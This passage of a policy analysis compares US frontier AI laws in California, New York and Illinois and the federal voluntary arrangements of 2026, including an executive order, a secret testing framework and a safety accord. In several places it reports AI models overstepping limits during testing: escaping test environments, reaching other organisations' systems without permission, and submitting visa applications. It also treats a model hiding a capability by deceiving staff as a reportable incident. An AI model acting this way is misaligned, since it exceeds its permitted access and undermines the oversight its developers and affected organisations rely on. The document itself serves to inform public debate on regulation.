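| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Unsafe release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
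| Shutdown | Build in the ability to shut down promptly before training | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety document | Publish and follow a protocol good enough to meet the duty of care | Publish and follow a framework whose standards the developer chooses |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm | Summarise whatever assessments the framework calls for |
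| Security | Protect the model against theft and misuse | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Internal use | Same care and safety rules as for public release | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; most categories require actual harm |
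| Whistleblowers | All employees and some contractors | Employees who work on incident risk |
| Large cloud customers | Providers must identify them | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Other remedies | Injunctions and damages | None for the attorney general in the act itself |
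| Changing the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, on a state department's advice |

The duty of care and the release ban would have let a court judge whether a model was safe enough. Under SB 53, a developer can comply by following its own framework and reporting honestly, no matter how dangerous its model is. Wiener's office confirmed that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, although victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

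SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine before a violation has hurt or threatened anyone. But its maximum fine is small. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, SB 1047's maximum for a first offence was ten times as high, and it rose with that cost.

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before it reached the governor. Earlier versions had required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, extended whistleblower protections to contractors, and set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million instead of the final $500 million. They had also let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly privacy committee listed these among the provisions that legislators dropped or narrowed to address opponents' objections. It noted that the audits had matched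 the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

### A dangerous capability found just before launch

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to launch it on Friday. On Monday its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. Under its framework, the company will not release a model with this capability until it has added certain safeguards. Adding them would take two months.

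If the company postpones the launch, it does not have to publish anything about the discovery yet, because the transparency report is due only at release. If it goes ahead, the report must summarise the risk assessment and its result, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its framework. The company may leave out details that would endanger the public, but it must describe and justify the omission as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

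The company would probably not have to report the discovery as an incident, because a dangerous capability is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule applies only to those incidents. If the model had concealed the capability by deceiving staff in their ordinary work, and this had materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report it. If employees were already using the model, any assessment of the risk from that use would go into the next confidential summary, which might be three months away.

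SB 53 gives no state official the power to stop the launch. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not approve models. The attorney general could sue the company afterwards for breaking its framework, but a $1 million fine is less than its revenue for four and a half hours. Several violations could bring several fines, though the law does not specify how to count violations. Because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, the attorney general might also seek an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but that argument would be difficult to win by Friday. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court directly to block the release as an unreasonable risk.

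An employee who worked on these risks could warn the attorney general and be legally protected from dismissal. But unless a court intervened, the company's executives and board would still make the decision.

The company may also rewrite its framework before a launch. The law requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but requires no waiting period or approval. Read literally, the law lets the company remove the promise on Wednesday, launch on Friday and publish the new framework four weeks later.

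The attorney general could dispute that reading. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the old version might still apply until the company publishes the new one. The framework must also explain how the company updates it, and the company could violate the law by skipping a promised step, such as a board vote. A careful company would therefore publish the new framework and its reasons before Friday. It could then release the model without the safeguards and still comply with SB 53.

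### Who supported and opposed the bill

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after legislators amended it for the last time. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. In 2024 Anthropic had asked for a bill that required companies to publish safety plans but did not dictate their contents, and SB 53 came much closer to that than SB 1047 had. The company said the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did. It also feared that without a law, developers would have a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete as models became more powerful.

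This is a developer's version of the argument that only law can bind developers, applied to disclosure. It also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, because Anthropic already publishes its safety policy and gains when its rivals have to do the same. But Anthropic also asked for more than the bill required. It wanted developers to describe their tests in more detail and regulators to have the power to update the rules, a power legislators had just taken away from the attorney general.

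On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had done both. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer could have satisfied a binding state law through an agreement that no law required.

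SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state law.

Meta and Google, which had fought SB 1047, do not appear in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents, nor does OpenAI. Trade groups did most of the public arguing. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the industry's largest names had put millions of dollars into a last-minute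 campaign against the bill.

These three trade groups objected that the bill regulated developers by size when small companies could also build dangerous models. They quoted the expert group, which had warned against thresholds based on general features of a company, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. SB 53 does not require a safety framework from a small company with a very capable model, which is a real gap. But the trade groups left out that Bommasani and colleagues had also said a revenue threshold may be appropriate when the aim is to protect startups. SB 53 uses revenue this way. It determines which companies it covers by compute, then reduces the burden on those with less revenue.

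The groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, and said a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The final law bases the fine on the severity of the violation and lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but it does not provide a period for correcting mistakes without penalty.

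OpenAI has since changed its position. The blogger Alex Goryachev (2026) reports that on 22 August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to cover monitoring models during training and evaluation, after one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Forkast, a news site, Lehane calls the new approach "reverse federalism", meaning that state rules can become the national standard in practice. Under SB 53, an escape that injures nobody is reportable only if it involves the kind of deception the law describes or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

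### Why Newsom signed

Stronger support in the legislature does not explain why the governor's decision changed. The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September, close to the 30 to 9 that SB 1047 received at the same stage.

Newsom said SB 53 struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). His office presented the law as a response to the experts he had appointed, who said it moved California towards "trust but verify". His office also said the law filled a gap left by the federal government. Newsom's veto message had allowed for a state law if Congress failed to act, and a year later Congress still had not.

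Wiener also worked more closely with the governor this time and thanked the administration for helping refine the bill. That cooperation probably reduced the risk of another veto, though the public record does not show which late amendments the governor's office requested.

Newsom's objections that SB 1047 failed to address small models and high-risk uses also apply to SB 53, but they evidently bothered him less in a law that mainly required disclosure. His statement again stressed how many leading AI companies California had, and the simplest explanation for his signature is that SB 53 burdened those companies much less than SB 1047 would have.

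### Enforceable promises, or rules that companies write themselves

Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies" the industry's voluntary commitments, which is largely true. Before the law, a developer could publish a safety framework, ignore it and then delete it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supported the bill, said developers had fewer legal requirements than "sandwich shops". A large developer now has to keep a framework, follow it, and give public reasons for any material change. The attorney general can punish a company for giving a false account of what it did. Employees who see their company break its framework can report a violation of law, where previously it might have been only a violation of company policy.

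The opposing view is that a company that writes its own rules will choose rules it can easily follow. KQED made a similar point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and the Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch". SB 53 may even encourage weaker promises. A developer can be fined for breaking a commitment such as "we will not release a model that can help a novice make a virus", but "we will consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. The law sets no minimum standard that would stop a developer from replacing the first wording with the second.

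A developer that drops a safety commitment mainly risks public criticism, and how much that matters depends on the company. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and explained its reasons publicly. The law requires developers to disclose such a change but does not let the state reject it.

Both views therefore describe the law correctly. SB 53 makes it harder for developers to break their commitments secretly, but they can still commit to less. Competition could lead developers to weaken their frameworks, the problem that critics of voluntary commitments wanted law to solve.

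Independent audits would have told the attorney general whether companies were following their frameworks, though they would not have fixed the frameworks' content. Without audits, the state depends on developers' own reports and on whistleblowers. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the bill carries out one of the expert group's main recommendations. The law takes effect in January 2027, and participation is voluntary.

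## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law

New York went from a ban on unsafe releases to a disclosure law with one bill, whereas California needed a veto and a second bill. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which included a release ban much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to replace almost the whole text. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 closely follows SB 53 but adds a regulator.

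Two Democrats sponsored the bill, Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn. A June 2025 statement on its passage, published by the New York State Senate, said that the bill "ensures no one has an incentive to cut corners". This reflects the argument that competition pushes developers to cut corners, and the June text of the bill partly acted on it.

### The bill as passed and the law as amended

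Legislators had softened the bill before they voted on it. An earlier draft, also published by the New York State Senate, required an independent audit every year, protected employees who reported a serious risk even if their company had broken no law, and made a company write a safety plan before training its first covered model. The bill that passed dropped all three provisions. It also narrowed a developer's responsibility for other people's crimes. The draft required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, while under the final bill the harm also had to be reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

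The table compares the bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the chapter amendment that replaced it.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | After the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; also models distilled from these for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later training |
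| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Unsafe release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer describes its own and follows them |
| Independent audit | None | None |
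| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Incidents covered | Include stolen weights and failed controls that show an increased risk | Mostly those that have already hurt someone |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | None in the act |
| State office | None; documents go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
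| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The switch from spending to revenue mostly helps well-funded startups. A company that had spent $200 million training a model and sold little would have had every duty under the June bill, but now has only the lighter ones. The amendment also removed coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. The June bill would have covered a large developer's cheap copy of its own dangerous model, but the current law does not.

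Removing the release ban changed the law most. The June bill defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the attorney general could have asked a court to stop risky internal use as well as a public launch. New York's attorney general has a general power to seek injunctions against persistent illegality in business, but it is of little use here because releasing a dangerous model is no longer illegal in itself.

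The amended RAISE Act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, a form that lists the developer's owners, offices and contacts. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The amended law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to far fewer events. The June bill would have required a report when a developer's technical or administrative controls failed critically and the failure gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The amended law uses SB 53's list of incidents, which, apart from deception by a model, covers only events that have already caused harm.

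The later start also mattered because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in summer 2026. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after Hochul signed it, and would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape to New York within three days if the model was developed or operating at least partly in the state. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates Hochul's signing of the amendment to 27 March, so the release ban may technically have been law for about a week, though nobody appears to have used it.

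### How the governor gained leverage after the vote

New York's legislature normally finishes its session in June, and the governor acts on its bills over the rest of the year. Once the RAISE Act had passed, its opponents needed to persuade only Governor Hochul, rather than a majority in one chamber. She could veto the whole bill, and the legislature had not overridden a veto since 2006. The sponsors had to weigh accepting a weaker law against the likelihood of getting none. Most of the bargaining happened in private, with no hearing on the new text.

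Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that she eventually agreed to sign the bill as passed, and legislators agreed to enact her changes the following year. In theory this gave the sponsors some leverage, because the stricter text would stand if the legislature never passed the amendment. But legislators need the governor's signature on hundreds of other bills, and breaking such a promise would make every later deal harder. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January and finished passing it on 11 March.

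No public document lists who asked for each change. Hochul's stated aim was consistency with California. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, she called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. She signed eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and a law that matched California's was presumably easier to defend than a stricter one. Companies wanted much the same thing, since a single set of duties is cheaper to meet. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version she signed. The sponsors' account is harsher. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), their press release, accuses technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill the bill or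 water it down. (AI investors also spent money against Bores when he ran for Congress.)

Hochul described the changes as "clarifications" that added published safety frameworks and 72-hour incident reports, but the June bill already required a published safety protocol and incident reports within 72 hours. Berman and Oberfield (*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025) thought she had also softened developers' liability by letting them argue that events were beyond their control. If they meant the clause that allows a developer to blame another person or factor, the June bill had an almost identical one. The smaller fines and the removal of the ban reduced developers' legal risk far more.

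The amendment also changed the law's declared purpose. In the opening findings, as published by the New York State Senate, the legislature notes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them disclose enough. It says it intends "to create more transparency".

### What Bores and Gounardes kept

The sponsors' press release lists several ways in which New York's law goes further than California's, and the statute's text supports most of these claims.

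- **Reporting:** The 72 hours run from the point at which a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened. California allows 15 days.
- **Detail:** A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which should make it harder to dispose of a subject in one vague sentence.
- **Fines:** Repeat violations cost up to $3 million, three times California's maximum.
- **A regulator:** The new office can write rules, and the large developers pay its costs.

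The June bill had no regulator, so in this respect the deal strengthened the law. The office may require further reports or publications, for instance about what happened after an incident. California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a comparable power to update the rules. The New York office can require more information but cannot set a safety standard. A large developer needs the office's agreement to change the quarterly schedule for its summaries of risk from internal use.

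New York did not restore the employee protections, which California's law includes. However, Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Attorney General Letitia James publicised a portal in September for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

### The state of the law in December 2026

The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September 2026, about three months before enforcement begins, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. He will oversee the law's introduction as deputy director.

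DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register, and must renew their disclosure statements every two years or whenever the information materially changes. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James announced a unit to enforce the law a week after the portal opened. She can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation. Like California's law, the act provides no such fine for smaller developers, although they must also report incidents.

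Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. From January 2028 DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information from them, so the public might first read about a January 2027 incident a year later, without the developer's name. DIGIT may share incident reports with other government bodies, whose officials could therefore learn of it sooner. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through a secure system that financial regulators already use.

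New York is also building some technical capacity. On 10 November, Hochul announced a research centre that will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the state access to their models, so the state would need a company's agreement to test an unreleased model.

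### The Illinois audit law

Illinois moved much faster. SB 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025, apparently as a placeholder, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Its co-sponsors included leading Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, eight weeks after the first amendment was filed. OpenAI backed the bill and industry trade groups opposed it, da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

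Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats New York's and California's laws. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the registration duty and the fines from New York, and the whistleblower protections from California. Unlike those laws, it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

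Representative Daniel Didech, who later became SB 315's chief House sponsor, had already proposed yearly audits in February 2025 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The wording that passed closely follows the clause New York dropped that spring. Both require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance".

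The clause does less in Illinois than it would have done in New York, because there is less to comply with. New York's draft would have had auditors check compliance with a section that banned unreasonably risky releases. In Illinois they check whether the developer:

- published a framework covering the required subjects, and followed it;
- issued a transparency report with each new model;
- sent the state its summaries of risk from internal use;
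- told the truth about its risks and safeguards.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The audit does not cover incident reports or the treatment of whistleblowers, which other parts of the act address.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must show that it is competent, including that it has experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or keep an approved list. The act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but have not yet been settled for AI safety. The first auditors will therefore have much freedom to decide what counts as an adequate audit,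 and developers will have some freedom to choose an auditor whose view they like.

Auditors can see unredacted documents and anything else they reasonably need. The developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy material or take notes. These restrictions are understandable when the material includes security plans for model weights, but they will make a contested finding harder to document.

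### What happens after a bad audit

Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of testing for biological weapons risks before every release, and in 2028 the company launches a model after four days of testing. The auditor must describe the deviation and the company's reasons for it, and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

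There is no automatic penalty, and the company does not have to accept the recommendations or withdraw the model. The attorney general could sue the company for breaking its own framework, which violates the act, and seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Not hiring an auditor carries the same maximum penalty.

As under SB 53, the company could also weaken its framework and then pass the next audit without testing for any longer. The auditor checks the testing only against what the company promised, so the first audit might also have been clean if the company had never promised biological testing.

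Officials can ask to see the full report, but the company may still remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. New York's abandoned draft would have let companies redact the version shown to officials only where federal law required it.

Even so, an unfavorable audit would give the attorney general evidence from outside the company that the developer had broken a promise, which California's attorney general still lacks. It might also help someone suing the developer for negligence, since the act leaves other legal remedies in place. A published report signed by a lead auditor is also much harder for a company to dismiss than an anonymous complaint.

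Developers can avoid the audit only by following a federal standard that Illinois has approved and that requires equivalent audits, and Congress has not enacted such a standard.

### Stronger duties, or a settled model of disclosure

Lawyers disagree about where the three laws are heading. Cooley (2026) suggests that Illinois may have begun a new phase in which companies must show that their safety processes work, not just describe them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises the similarities between the laws and argues that they have created a national standard in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. For frontier developers, the texts better support Davis Wright Tremaine's view, because the central definitions are nearly identical in wording and a framework written for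 New York would need few changes for Illinois.

Cooley is right that checks on developers have become stricter. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours, the fine for repeat violations tripled, New York created a dedicated regulator, and Illinois added audits. The audits are the best evidence that a dropped provision can return. Legislators in California and New York dropped audit requirements in 2025, but a year later no member of the Illinois House voted against them.

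But the duties have hardly changed since SB 53. None of the three states' laws lets an official block a release or sets a level of risk that a model must stay below. California's legislature passed a release ban in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in 2025, but the governor had it removed, and Illinois left it out of its law. Illinois's law is also weaker than New York's in at least one respect, because it went back to asking how a developer "approaches" each subject, without the detail New York requires. The stricter provisions also take effect later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the RAISE Act follows a year later, and Illinois's audits start a year after that, so a developer could publish its first audit report as late as early 2029.

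The three states' laws penalize lying about safety much more than being unsafe. This is a mixed result for the argument that only law can bind developers. Legislatures can evidently pass rules that companies cannot drop, and with growing support, but so far these rules require companies only to keep and explain their promises.

No fourth state appears to have enacted a comparable law by the end of November 2026. Legislatures elsewhere have continued to regulate particular uses of AI. Pennsylvania, for example, enacted a law against deceptive AI advertising in October, according to Sidley's list of AI developments. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors, although the Illinois vote suggests that Republican legislators will vote for such a law.

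New York may be the first to go further. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul plans to make AI regulation a key topic of her next annual address to the legislature. In September she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

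## The voluntary federal arrangements of 2026

While New York and Illinois were adding duties for frontier developers, the Trump administration tried to manage some of the same risks through voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show officials their most capable models early. The White House completed a testing framework under that order in August, and six companies signed a safety accord on 29 September. None of these arrangements is binding law, because a company can decline to take part or withdraw at any time.

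### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), defines "covered frontier models" by their skill at cyberattacks rather than by the computing power used to train them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not qualify if it were only mediocre at cyberattacks.

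Measuring a model's ability directly avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but the test is secret, so a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model passes.

A developer may ask whether a model qualifies while it is still in development. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and possibly for as little as one, before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and officials choose together for early access. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, though news reports often described the arrangement as a preview before public release. The wording does not cover a developer that skips the partners and releases directly to the public.

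The order does not tell officials what to do if they find something alarming. Its other sections suggest that it mainly aimed to give defenders a head start on attackers. Agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. Helping defenders is a sensible use of a model that is good at hacking, but it differs from judging whether the model is safe to release.

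No official can approve or block a release under the order. One clause states that nothing in its section authorises a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, so Congress could still create one. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, slightly overstates this by describing the order as prohibiting compulsory licensing.

The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and need only consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The order thus moved the most sensitive judgement from a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the centre, apparently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards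 for Super Intelligence, to report informally to one of its offices. The report said this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### Why the administration changed course

Sixteen months after revoking Biden's reporting duties, President Trump invited developers to give officials access to the models themselves. The most likely cause of the invitation is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) said the model could detect highly complicated software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, and cited Anthropic's statement that it had already found thousands.

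The preview probably strengthened the position of those in the administration who were concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* refers to months of reported internal debate in which these national security concerns were a main consideration. Those who wanted less oversight won at least one concession. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that the original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Most of the wording was settled by late May. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

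The administration's view of regulation changed less than the invitation suggests. The order opens by praising the removal of Biden's "bureaucratic constraints" and refusing to stifle the industry with burdensome rules. It then acknowledges that advanced AI creates new national security problems. By treating these as cybersecurity problems, the president could act without conceding that developers needed regulating.

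### The secret framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the testing framework. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

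The largest companies evidently saw the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. On 9 September, 28 organisations used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish it. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some passages, but not the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the terms only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The framework was still unpublished the following day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

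Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued, calling the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). In September the government sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted.

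A second response, on 30 October, disclosed even less. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the government had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

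The government had to list what it was withholding, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The exemptions it claimed for the document include one for classified information, which is plausible for a document about cyber tests, and one that mainly protects legal advice and internal deliberations. The second is harder to justify if the document is the final version, because officials have already discussed the framework with companies. The White House does not appear to have published any version by early December.

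Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues that the president is in fact regulating AI through a secret framework that decides which models companies can release. The order does not support his claim that officials have that power. But outsiders cannot check whether the seven pages include consequences for refusing, and even if they do not, a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse.

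### The accord of 29 September

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models accessing outside systems without permission during evaluations, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, rather than a term for machines cleverer than people.

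According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
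3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The president told reporters the accord was "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, but no court could enforce it. It had no penalties, no enforcer and, when the companies signed it, no deadlines.

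The fourth layer addresses the risk that staff who find a problem may be unable to make executives act on it. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach directors. That helps only if the directors can prevail over the executives, which OpenAI's directors could not do in 2023.

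### Compared with the commitments of July 2023

The administration had rejected Biden's approach to AI, but it returned to the method he had started with, voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both documents.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Other signatories | Amazon, Inflection, Microsoft | Nvidia, xAI |
| Testing | Staff and outsiders attack new systems to find weaknesses | Continuous monitoring during training and deployment |
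| Role of outsiders | Test the model | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Internal audit team | Not among the main commitments | Yes |
| Board oversight | Not among the main commitments | An independent committee |
| Security | Protect model weights from theft | Keep the model from breaking into other systems |
| Reports | Publish each system's capabilities and limitations | Report to the board committee |
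| Labelling | Watermarks for AI-generated audio and images | Not among the four layers |
| Penalty for breach | None | None |

The accord commits a company's management to more than the 2023 commitments did. Its treatment of security also reflects how far models have advanced since 2023, when the main worry was that somebody might steal a model. But the public would learn less than under the 2023 commitments, because the four layers send information up within the company and none of them requires it to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government.

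Illinois's audit law, by contrast, makes the findings public and lets the attorney general enforce the duty. But the accord's auditor has the more useful task on paper of assessing whether the controls work, rather than mainly whether the developer followed its own framework.

### What the companies have done so far

On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On the day of the signing, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) had reported a plan for a ten-person safety board. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a signatory that advertised an outside audit it never had would take some legal risk, but the penalty would be for the false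 claim rather than for skipping the audit.

An Anthropic model prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action. A State Department spokesman said the model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. The force told developers to report incidents and began work under a 120-day deadline, which falls around mid-February 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

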